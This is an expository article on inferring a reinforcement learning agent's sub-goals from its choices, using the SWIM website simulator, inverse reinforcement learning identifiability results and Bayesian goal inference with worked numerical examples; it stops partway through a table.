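# Inferring which sub-goals a reinforcement learning agent pursued from its choices among alternatives

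## The task and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback which actions to take. Such a program often has to balance conflicting aims, such as providing fast service and keeping costs down. After any single action, someone may want to know which aim it served and which aims the other available actions would have served. This is most useful to the people who build these systems, because they choose the feedback but cannot easily foresee the behaviour it will produce.

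### A website that adjusts itself

The running example is a simulated website. In *SWIM* (2018), Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan simulate a site rather than run a real one because real servers are expensive to set up, conditions are never exactly the same from one run to the next, and the experiments take too long. Their simulator, also called SWIM, can simulate a cluster of 60 servers handling 18 hours of traffic, about 29 million requests, in five minutes on a laptop.

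A load balancer spreads visitors' requests over a pool of servers. Every response carries mandatory content, such as the details of a product, and some also carry optional content, such as recommendations of related products. Optional content brings in more revenue but takes more computing. A setting called the dimmer controls the share of responses that include it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, used a reinforcement learning program to control this site. At each time step the program takes one of five actions: add a server, remove a server, raise the dimmer, lower the dimmer, or change nothing ("No Adaptation"). Lowering the dimmer relieves the servers at once, but a new server has to boot first, which takes 60 seconds in *POLARIS* (2025), a later experiment on the same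 simulator.

The program has to balance three sub-goals, and each has its own score.

| Sub-goal | Depends on | Score per time step | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User satisfaction | average latency x | 0.5 up to x = 0.02; from there a straight line down to −0.5 at x = 1; beyond that, −0.5 − (x − 1)/20 | 4 |
| Revenue | request rate λ and dimmer d | τ · λ · (d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M) | 2 |
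| Running costs | number of servers s | −τ · c · s | 1 |

Here τ is the length of a time step, R_O and R_M are the rewards for serving a request with and without optional content, and c is the cost of running one server. Metzger and colleagues multiply each of the three scores by its weight, add the results, and subtract 0.1 whenever the program changes anything. The deduction accounts for the overhead of a change and discourages jerky behaviour.

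The weights alone don't determine the order of importance. Doubling c has the same effect as doubling the weight on running costs, so the balance also depends on the units. It depends on the shape of the formulas too. Between x = 0.02 and x = 1, an extra 0.1 of latency lowers the satisfaction score by about 0.1, but above x = 1 the same increase lowers it by only 0.005. Making visitors wait even longer on a badly overloaded site therefore barely changes the score, which most people probably wouldn't guess from the name "user satisfaction".

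### How the agent learns and chooses

Metzger and colleagues take their standard vocabulary from the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent is the program that makes the choices. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment. For SWIM, this is chiefly the rate at which requests arrive, the throughput (how many requests the site handles) and the response time. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) describes an earlier version of the same work, and its display of the agent's behaviour plots twelve state variables, including the current dimmer value and whether a server is booting. When the agent takes an action, the site moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the formula that produces this number, here the weighted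 sum from the table together with the deduction for changes.

A reward measures how well an action turned out in the short term. Adding a server quickly brings costs and a deduction, but waiting times shorten only after the server has booted. An agent that considered only the next reward would have little reason to add one. The agent therefore estimates an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s.

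The agent learns these estimates by correcting them. After each action it has a reward r and a new state s′, and it moves its old estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. One estimate thus leans on another, and news of a delayed benefit travels backwards step by step, from the states where the benefit arrives to the earlier decisions that led there. Since request rates and response times vary continuously, no table could hold a value for every state. The SWIM agent uses a neural network to approximate Q, and nobody can read the reasons for a choice off the network's weights.

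The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Metzger and colleagues use online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps learning while the system is in real use. Their agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. This random choice is called exploration, and without it the agent would never discover that another action works better. Developers often lower ε as learning stabilises.

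Exploration can mislead an observer who tries to infer an agent's sub-goals from its actions. Suppose the agent adds a server because of a random draw. The extra capacity may well increase revenue later, but the agent did not add the server for the sake of revenue or any other sub-goal. An observer who sees only the action cannot tell that it was not aimed at a sub-goal.

### The three questions and the people who ask them

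Metzger and colleagues asked 54 software engineers, among other things, which overall goal the agent pursued, which sub-goal its chosen action served, and which sub-goals the rejected alternatives would have served. These answers can differ, since an agent whose decisions mostly favour user satisfaction can still add a server on one occasion mainly for revenue. Answering the question about alternatives requires an estimate of what the other actions would have brought, because a record of rewards received covers only the actions the agent took.

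Developers need these answers because they can get the reward function wrong without noticing. They use online learning so that a running system can handle situations they could not foresee and actions whose exact effects they could not predict, but they still write the reward function by hand. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, likewise give verification and debugging as developers' reasons for wanting explanations.

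Gajcin and colleagues' own test case, a simulated bike-sharing scheme, shows how easily one sub-goal in a reward formula can dominate another. The agent moves bikes between stations, and its reward is −100 times the shortage of bikes minus 0.01 times the number of bikes moved. One action moves at most ten bikes, so the largest possible transfer reduces the reward by 0.1, as much as a thousandth of a unit of shortage does. The transfer sub-goal can therefore do little more than break ties between actions that leave the same shortage. Gajcin and colleagues may have intended this, but a developer who had hoped for a real compromise between the sub-goals would have to find out from the agent's choices that there wasn't one.

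Metzger and colleagues adapted their reward for SWIM from Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2017), *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*, which puts the aims in a strict order. The site must first keep its average response time under a limit, then show as much optional content as possible, and only then save on servers. The original utility function (the score for each time interval) counts savings only when revenue is already at its maximum, so saving on servers never justifies withholding optional content.

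Even that carefully designed function could favour the configuration with the fewest servers when every available configuration would miss the response-time limit. Removing servers from an overloaded site makes the backlog grow faster, so Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues added an exception by hand for one of the two controllers they compared.

A weighted sum does not preserve the strict order of aims, because large enough savings on servers can outweigh a loss of revenue. In one stretch of the simulation, after learning had settled, the request rate rose and stayed high. Over the first few steps, the agent cut the number of servers from ten to eight and lowered the dimmer from 0.1 to 0. Metzger and colleagues note that more servers would have allowed the dimmer to rise again without hurting user satisfaction. The agent's choice was therefore wrong under the original order of aims, though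 it may have been right under the weighted sum. They leave that judgement to the developers, who may regard the strategy as a bug and change the reward function.

The list of sub-goals is a design decision. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs SWIM with a controller that plans ahead from a model of the site instead of learning by reinforcement. Its sub-goals are a low rate of timeouts, low cost and high revenue. All three have equal weight by default, but at peak times the weight on revenue rises to 0.6 and the other two fall to 0.2 each. The controller then responds with more optional content or more servers, whereas the agent of Metzger and colleagues responded to a rise in requests by switching optional content off. Each response can be correct under its own reward, so the answer "it served user satisfaction" is meaningful only relative to a particular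 list of sub-goals and way of scoring them.

### What "the agent's goal" can mean

So far, "goal" has meant any of three things that usually coincide but sometimes differ: the reward that developers used in training, the value estimates that drive the agent's choices, or the aim that an observer attributes to the agent after watching it.

Many researchers would say that an agent's goals are determined by its reward. This view rests on the reward hypothesis, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* as the assumption that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximization of a reward signal. They count it among the field's dogmas. Someone who accepts the hypothesis must still ask whether a given agent has learned to make the choices its reward requires, and whether an observer could tell.

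One decision from the SWIM simulation shows the gap. At the thirteenth step of the stretch just described, the request rate was still high, eight servers were running and the dimmer was at 0. The agent chose No Adaptation, as it had for several steps. Feit and colleagues split the action values for this decision by sub-goal and found that the revenue values alone favoured adding a server, while the running-cost values alone favoured removing one.

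If the goal is the reward used in training, the agent had the same goal at this step as at every other, which was the weighted total minus 0.1 for any change, and no single sub-goal was the goal. Part of the reason to choose No Adaptation was that it avoids this deduction, which is separate from user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. A question that offers only those three sub-goals as answers leaves out that reason.

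The value estimates allow a more specific answer. User satisfaction contributed most to the value of No Adaptation, so it is the natural candidate for the sub-goal that the action served. But adding a server came a close second, and Feit and colleagues point out that user satisfaction alone would not have put No Adaptation ahead. The small contribution from running costs put it ahead. It is therefore fair to say either that the action served user satisfaction, which contributed most, or that running costs decided the choice.

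These estimates can also be wrong about the reward. Feit and colleagues warn that the agent might favour lowering the dimmer because its effect is immediate, while the benefit of a new server comes late. Suppose the network had underestimated that delayed benefit at step thirteen. The agent would then have passed up adding a server even though doing so would have earned more total reward. A developer who knew the reward function exactly would predict the wrong action, and the bug would be in the learning rather than in the reward weights.

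An observer who can't see these numbers sees a busy site with fewer servers than before, no recommendations on its pages, and an agent that does nothing about it. The observer might reasonably guess that the agent is saving money or that it is stuck. Both guesses miss user satisfaction, which had the largest share in the choice, and both fit badly with the agent's next action, which was to add a server. People can misidentify an agent's goals even when they are given explanations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users could identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman. Only one of four explanation methods led to better answers than guessing, and the users were generally overconfident.

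The questions about the chosen action and its alternatives are best read as questions about the agent's value estimates, because the agent used those estimates to choose. On this reading, an observer's answer is correct if it matches the estimates. A developer looking for a bug also has to check, separately, whether the estimates match the reward and whether the reward matches what the developers meant. An outsider often has only a record of states and actions, without the estimates or the reward function.

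## Checking whether behaviour alone can reveal the goal

An outside observer of the SWIM website sees requests arrive, servers start and stop, and the dimmer move. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from such behaviour. In the best case, the observer has watched long enough to know which action the agent takes in every state, and the agent has learned perfectly and never explores, so it always takes an action with the highest true action value. Even then, the reward function is not identifiable, because unlimited data of this kind would still fit more than one reward function, and those functions can differ a great deal.

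### What one choice establishes

If an optimal agent takes action a in state s, then Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every rejected alternative b. The SWIM agent has five actions, so each state gives the observer four inequalities. When the agent chooses No Adaptation, the observer learns that the Q-value of adding a server was no higher, but not whether it was equal, slightly lower or far lower.

An action value is a sum of expected future rewards, so each inequality also restricts the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell that gives the exact restriction when there are finitely many states and each state has its own reward. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

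(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the future reward expected after the agent's own action with that expected after a.

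An observer who knows the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, can calculate everything in this formula except R. This leaves a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. If two different reward functions satisfy them, so does every weighted average of the two, so a continuous range of reward functions could explain the behaviour.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

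Any behaviour is consistent with every state giving the agent the same reward, because every action is then optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no series of observations can rule this out. They set the case aside because observers usually have reason to believe that the agent has a real goal.

Changing the units of reward doesn't change behaviour either. An optimal agent acts the same whether four states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For SWIM, doubling all three weights and the deduction for changes would leave every choice the same. This doesn't matter for inferring sub-goals, because their relative weights stay the same.

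Potential shaping is more troublesome. It turns a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, assigns a number of one's choice to each state (0 to any state in which the task ends). Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose a website has two states, slow and fast, and an agent can either stay in the current state or switch to the other. Let γ = 0.5, and let R be 1 if the site is fast after the action and 0 otherwise. Let Φ(slow) = 0 and Φ(fast) = 4.

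| Move | R | Added term | R′ | Action value under R | Action value under R′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slow → slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| slow → fast | 1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| fast → fast | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| fast → slow | 0 | −4 | −4 | 1 | −3 |

Under both reward functions, the agent makes a slow site fast and keeps it fast, and in both states the better action's value is exactly 1 higher. Yet a developer would describe the two goals differently. R rewards the agent for a fast site. R′ rewards it for speeding the site up, penalises it at each step while the site is fast, and penalises it heavily for slowing the site down. The terms added in R′ cancel along any path, because the amount added for reaching a state is subtracted at the next step for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change that.

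### How much ambiguity each kind of data leaves

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which reward functions cannot be told apart using unlimited data of various kinds. Many reward functions fit an optimal agent's behaviour, even if the observer sees every optimal action in every state. One can assign any total value to each state, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve this value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. In the two-state example, lowering the reward for fast → slow from 0 to −9 lowers that move's action value from 1 to −8. This increases the better action's lead from 1 to 10 but doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

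An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that always takes the best action. Under Boltzmann choice, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), so the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. With β = 1, an agent facing two actions takes the better one 73% of the time if its Q is higher by 1, and 99.995% of the time if its Q is higher by 10. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the differences in Q from how often the agent takes each action.

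Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of ambiguity then remain. One is potential shaping, since R and R′ in the table give identical leads. The other is a change in how an action's reward depends on its chance outcome, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if an action makes the site fast half the time and slow half the time, rewards of 1 for fast and 0 for slow lead to the same choices as rewards of 3 and −2, because both average 0.5.

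The SWIM agent's exploration ignores action values. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, it takes each of the four inferior actions 2% of the time, whether that action is nearly as good as the best or disastrous. Its mistakes therefore don't reveal how strong its preferences are, and the observer is left with only the inequalities.

Comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, can reveal more about the reward than either kind of behaviour. Typically a person looks at two runs and says which is better. Skalse and colleagues show that if people's errors follow the Boltzmann pattern and the comparisons include fragments of any length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Perfect judges would be less useful because their answers give only an order, whereas the error rate of imperfect judges also shows how much better one run is than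 the other. If the comparisons cover only complete runs from the start, some potential shaping remains undetermined. However, these comparisons reveal the judge's reward function, and the SWIM agent does not rank runs, so an observer of the website has no such data.

Whether ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Most of it is harmless if the aim is to build a second agent that performs well on the same website, because any reward function with the right optimal policies will do. But explaining why the agent rejected an extra server requires information that an optimal agent's behaviour does not reveal.

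### When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer assumes an optimal agent, any deviation from that assumption can lead to a wrong inference. An observer who instead assumes Boltzmann choice will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, provided the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

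A well-trained agent that explores at random, like the one on SWIM, meets that condition. But the observer can rank all policies correctly only if they are mistaken about nothing other than β. An observer who mistook the SWIM agent's random exploration for Boltzmann choice would conclude that all four inferior actions were equally bad, which would be a poor basis for claims about the rejected alternatives.

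Errors about the discount factor γ or the dynamics are worse. Suppose an observer of the two-state website believed that γ was 0.5 and settled on R′, when the agent was in fact maximising R with γ = 0.9. Under the true discount factor, maximising R′ leads to the opposite behaviour, because the fee of 1 per step for a fast site adds up to 10, so it is better to pay the fine of 4 once and stay slow. Skalse and Abate prove that this danger is general. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the functions rank policies. After any change in the dynamics, or a change in γ wherever actions matter at all, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 from each other. This is a worst case, and a sensible inference method might avoid it, but the data alone do not rule it out.

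The observer must also know what the alternatives were. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues in which a mistaken list of available options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. For example, if a site had already reached its maximum number of servers, an observer who didn't know this would think the agent chose not to add one to save money.

### Dividing a reward into sub-goals

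Sub-goals bring a further problem, even for an observer who somehow knows the total reward. The argument needs only arithmetic and does not come from the papers discussed above. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, R₁ + R₂. Take any function g of states and actions and move it from one part to the other:

(R₁ + g) + (R₂ − g) = R₁ + R₂.

Shifting a function from one sub-goal's reward to another's leaves the total reward unchanged in every situation. The total action values are therefore unchanged too, and an agent that chooses by them behaves identically. With k sub-goals, an observer could freely shift k − 1 such functions.

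The choice of g can reverse the answers to questions about sub-goals. In an invented example, a single decision ends the task, so action values equal rewards. The new division of the reward adds 2 to satisfaction and subtracts 2 from revenue when the agent keeps its servers as they are.

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Satisfaction, new division | Revenue, new division | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
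| No Adaptation (chosen) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Add Server (rejected) | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In the original division, the agent left the servers alone for the sake of revenue, although adding one would have served satisfaction. In the new division, it left them alone for satisfaction, and adding one would have served neither sub-goal. We can't tell which division is right from the agent's Boltzmann mistakes, because they depend only on the total reward. Observing the agent in a different environment wouldn't help either, nor would knowing the total reward function itself.

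Something like this happens in practice. Metzger and colleagues report that all three reward channels (satisfaction, revenue and costs) rose while the agent chose No Adaptation, because the 0.1 deduction for changes no longer applied. They apparently subtracted the deduction from those three channels. A developer could have given it a separate channel instead without changing the total reward. Similarly, a business that counts revenue net of server costs would merge two of the channels, with no effect on the agent.

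The freedom disappears if the sub-goals have definitions that do not depend on the agent. In SWIM, satisfaction depends only on latency, and costs depend only on the number of servers. Any g moved from costs to satisfaction would therefore have to be a function of latency alone and also of the number of servers alone. Where the same number of servers occurs with many different latencies, and the same latency with many different numbers of servers, g must be a constant. But someone has to supply these definitions, because an observer cannot infer them from the agent's choices.

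### Inferring goals and competence together

So far the observer has had some model, right or wrong, of how the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer with no such model. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and wants to recover both R and p.

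Their basic theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. In particular, an agent that perfectly maximises R behaves exactly like an agent that has the reward function −R and perfectly minimises it. The two behave the same in every environment, so watching the agent elsewhere doesn't help tell them apart. On SWIM, the second agent's goal would be to annoy visitors and waste money, and it would always choose the actions that served that goal worst.

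Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not rule out that explanation, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

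Some empty explanations are among the simplest of all. One says that the agent looks one step ahead and receives a reward of 1 for taking the action it actually takes. Writing this down takes hardly any more effort than describing the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation of a human being is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine.

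Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of these would be enough. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

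For a software agent, a better reply is that somebody wrote the planner. The SWIM agent's developers know from its program that it estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. This requires no normative assumption, and it rules out the possibility that the agent is trying to minimise its reward. The conjecture about complexity is also much weaker here, since a training program and a reward formula may well be the shortest description of the agent's policy.

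Some uncertainty about the agent's competence remains. If the agent runs too few servers, an observer cannot tell whether it gives little weight to revenue and waiting times or underestimates how much a new server would help. The observer also cannot assume that the agent pursues the goal its developers trained it on.

### What narrows the candidates

Some of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in a single environment. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. If the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's path will differ between the two explanations. In one arrangement, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. That choice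 also puts a lower bound on how rewarding y is relative to x. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x.

An experimenter who can freely choose the environment's dynamics can measure an agent's reward function to any precision, apart from its units, unless the agent has nothing to gain. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each round. For each remaining state, they then offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the worst and best states. They adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes. Because the experimenter can test all states at once, measuring a thousand states to within one hundredth of the range would take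 about 27 environments.

Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also tried a version in which they could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single environment, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5 on average, even with the best of the many settings they tried. For repeated experiments, they propose choosing each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

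These results assume that the reward depends only on the state. This excludes potential shaping, because the added term depends on both the old state and the new one. If rewards can depend on both states, R and R′ produce the same behaviour under all dynamics with the same γ, so no arrangement of walls can distinguish them. A different discount factor can distinguish them, as in the two-state website example. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that several environments also reduce the ambiguity for a common model of noisy choice, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. They also report that Metelli and colleagues (2023) extended this to environments with constraints.

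Applying the method to SWIM would be slow. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment as soon as observation begins. A person or a mouse may adjust quickly to a new wall, but the SWIM agent has no model of its environment to replan with, so it must learn new values by trial. Metzger and colleagues began their example only at time step 22,575, once learning had settled. Until learning settled again in a changed environment, the agent's choices would partly reflect which actions had been rewarded in the old one. Varying the traffic is easier, but it mostly lets the observer see more states of the same environment.

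The observer also has to know the dynamics, since they determine what each rejected action would have led to. This is feasible for the simulator, which the observer can run, but doubtful for a real website, where even the developers often cannot predict exactly what an action will do.

Fixing the list of possible goals in advance probably helps most. Suppose the observer knows SWIM's three formulas but not the weights, and calculates that leaving out a server would reduce future revenue by 1 unit and running costs by 3 units, with no effect on satisfaction or the deduction. If an optimal agent leaves the server out, its weight on revenue can be at most three times its weight on costs. This rules out a ratio of 4 to 1, but allows 1 to 1 as well as the true ratio of 2 to 1. Further choices in other states would narrow the range, although a finite number of them usually won't narrow it to a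 single ratio.

If only a few goals are possible, one choice in a single state may be enough to identify the agent's goal, provided that each candidate would lead to a different action there. An observer who allows for mistakes by the agent can assign probabilities to the candidates instead of ruling them out. Either way, if the agent's real goal is not among the candidates, the observer will end up with whichever wrong goal best fits the behaviour.

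### The claim that inference is impossible

Metzger and colleagues justify building a tool that explains the agent's decisions by claiming that it is "impossible" to work out the "internal decision-making" of a realistically complex agent just by watching it at work. They offer no proof, and the results above only partly support the claim.

Unlike the observers in the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning, their observer sees the rewards as well as the states and actions. Someone who records the reward at every step can fit a formula to it, at least for situations that occurred. Potential shaping is then much less of a worry, because R and R′ assign visibly different rewards. If the record lists satisfaction, revenue and costs separately, it also shows how the developers divided the total. With a good simulator, the observer could then calculate which actions would be best.

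We would still not know the agent's own estimates. Two networks can choose the same actions throughout a record even if one rejects an extra server narrowly and the other by a wide margin. If "internal decision-making" means these estimates, Metzger and colleagues are right that observation does not determine them, and this is true even for an agent with only two actions. Complexity matters because it would make even valid inferences hard for people to carry out by hand.

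An agent's choices rule out some weightings of known sub-goals, and experiments in several environments can rule out many more, so "impossible" is too strong as a claim about goals in general. An observer can learn a good deal about how the agent trades sub-goals against each other if the sub-goals have fixed definitions, the environment's dynamics are known and the agent is competent.

The user study by Metzger and colleagues doesn't show how much people would infer without help, because all participants used the explanation tool. The researchers left out a comparison group because they assumed that people without the tool could only guess. But participants also received a list of the sub-goals and a description of what each action typically does. Anyone who knows that servers cost money could guess, without looking at the agent's values, that removing one would have served the sub-goal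 concerning running costs. A comparison group would have shown how many correct answers came from such background knowledge.

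## Weighing a choice against the rejected alternatives

Once an observer has a list of candidate goals, each choice the agent makes can be evidence for some of them and against others. How strong that evidence is depends on what else the agent could have done. If the agent removes a server when it could have added one, it is probably trying to save money. If removing a server was the only possible action, the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal from it.

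### From a choice to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this idea into arithmetic. The observer starts with a prior probability P(g) for each candidate goal g, which says how likely that goal seemed before the choice. The observer multiplies it by the probability that an agent with goal g would have made this choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent follows Boltzmann choice, this gives

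P(g | a) ∝ P(g) · exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q_g(s, b)).

Here a is the action the agent took in state s, Q_g is the action value if g is the goal, and ∝ means "proportional to". The sum runs over every available action b, including a and the rejected alternatives. If one of those alternatives would have been very attractive under goal g, the sum is large, so the choice of a was improbable under g and g becomes less likely.

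In an invented example, an agent makes a one-off decision about servers. Its goal is either to cut costs or to raise revenue. The two are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1.

| Action | Value if the goal is cost | Value if the goal is revenue | Probability under cost | Probability under revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a server | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
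| Add a server | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The agent removes a server. The probability that it is pursuing the cost goal is now 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88. Other menus and choices give other answers:

| Available actions | Agent's choice | Probability of the cost goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove, do nothing, add | Remove | 0.88 |
| Remove, add | Remove | 0.88 |
| Remove, do nothing | Remove | 0.73 |
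| Remove | Remove | 0.50 |
| Remove, do nothing, add | Do nothing | 0.50 |
| Remove, do nothing | Do nothing | 0.27 |

The agent removes a server in each of the first four rows, but this choice is much stronger evidence of its goal when it could have added one instead. The number of rejected alternatives matters less than whether the candidate goals assign them different values. Doing nothing has a value of 1 under both goals, so excluding it from the full set of options does not change the strength of the evidence.

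Inaction can also be evidence of a goal. When all three actions are available, doing nothing fits both goals equally well. But if the site already has its maximum number of servers, an agent that does nothing has passed up only a saving, so revenue becomes the more likely goal.

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, so its choices give no evidence about its goal. If the agent removes a server when it has the full menu, the probability of the cost goal is 0.73 for β = 0.5, 0.88 for β = 1, and 0.98 for β = 2. In the limit of infinite β, the agent never takes an inferior action, so a single choice rules out every goal under which a rejected alternative would have been better.

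### Where the inference goes wrong

An observer who overestimates β becomes too confident. If the agent is pursuing revenue with β = 0.5, it will still remove a server 19% of the time. An observer who sees this and believes β is 2 will be 98% sure of the cost goal, when 73% would be right. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the action values, so the candidate goals need comparable scales. If the revenue values were 0, 2 and 4 and the agent did nothing with the full menu available, the probability of the cost goal would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, because a revenue agent would now be more likely to add a server.

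Boltzmann choice also assumes that each error is independent of the others. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans et al., 2015) points out that people often depart from the best choice for other reasons, such as false beliefs. A trained agent can err in a similar way. Suppose its network underestimates how much servers contribute to revenue, and it removes one on three similar occasions. The same fault caused all three removals, so the second and third add little evidence about the agent's goal. An observer who counts them as independent nevertheless becomes 99.8% sure that the agent is trying to cut costs.

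Random exploration can also mislead an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice, because that model makes disastrous actions so unlikely that the observer reads far too much into one random draw. If removing a server had a value of −8 for revenue instead of 0, a revenue agent would do it about once in 30,000 decisions under the model. A revenue agent that picks at random among three actions 10% of the time would do it about once in 30. After seeing one such removal, the observer favours the cost goal by about 20,000 to 1, and the agent would have to add a server five times before revenue looked more likely again.

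An observer who knows how the agent explores can replace the Boltzmann probabilities with the actual ones, which here are 93.3% for the best action and 3.3% for each of the others. A single action then changes the odds between two sub-goals by at most a factor of 28, so one deliberate choice that favors the true sub-goal cancels a random action that favored the other.

For an agent like SWIM's, omitting a goal from the list of candidates probably distorts the inference more than any of these errors. Suppose the observer adds a third candidate, an even balance of cost and revenue. All three actions are then worth 1, so a balanced agent takes each a third of the time. After a removal, the probability of the pure cost goal is 0.61 instead of 0.88, and the balanced goal gets 0.31. The candidates should therefore be different sets of weights, not single sub-goals. Even then, the result describes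 the agent's overall goal, not the sub-goal that a particular action served.

Because the formula always rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, one candidate can get a high probability even when every candidate is wrong. For example, an agent that cares only about avoiding the deduction for changes does nothing every time at the server limit, and after three such decisions the observer is 95% sure that it is pursuing revenue. The observer can guard against this error by checking how well the most probable candidate predicts the behaviour. A revenue agent with β = 1 would do nothing in only 73% of these decisions, so the probability of it doing nothing 20 times in a row is about 1 in 500. But an observer who is free to raise β can make the revenue candidate fit even that run.

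Being wrong about which alternatives the agent had can reverse the inference. If the agent does nothing when its only alternative was to remove a server, the probability that it was pursuing revenue is 0.73. An observer who wrongly thinks the only alternative was to add a server will assign 0.73 to cost instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot wrongly thinks they had. The robot then shifts its belief strongly towards the opposite reward. Some mistakes about the alternatives do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which were available may be able to choose a safer assumption.

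### How people infer goals from movement

People seem to weigh rejected alternatives in much the same way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of an "alien", a small circle moving across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings for 99 clips with the predictions of Bayes' rule and Boltzmann choice, assuming that the alien preferred shorter paths.

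The gap in the wall affected people's ratings even when the alien didn't use it. When the wall was solid, an alien walking around it could equally well have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about the same. When a gap offered a shortcut to B, people rated B lower if the alien took the same path around the wall instead of the shortcut.

Baker and colleagues tried several assumptions about what kinds of goal the alien could have. They also tested a rule of thumb that ignores the path and picks the goal the alien has just moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

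| Model | Rating the current goal | Rating an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
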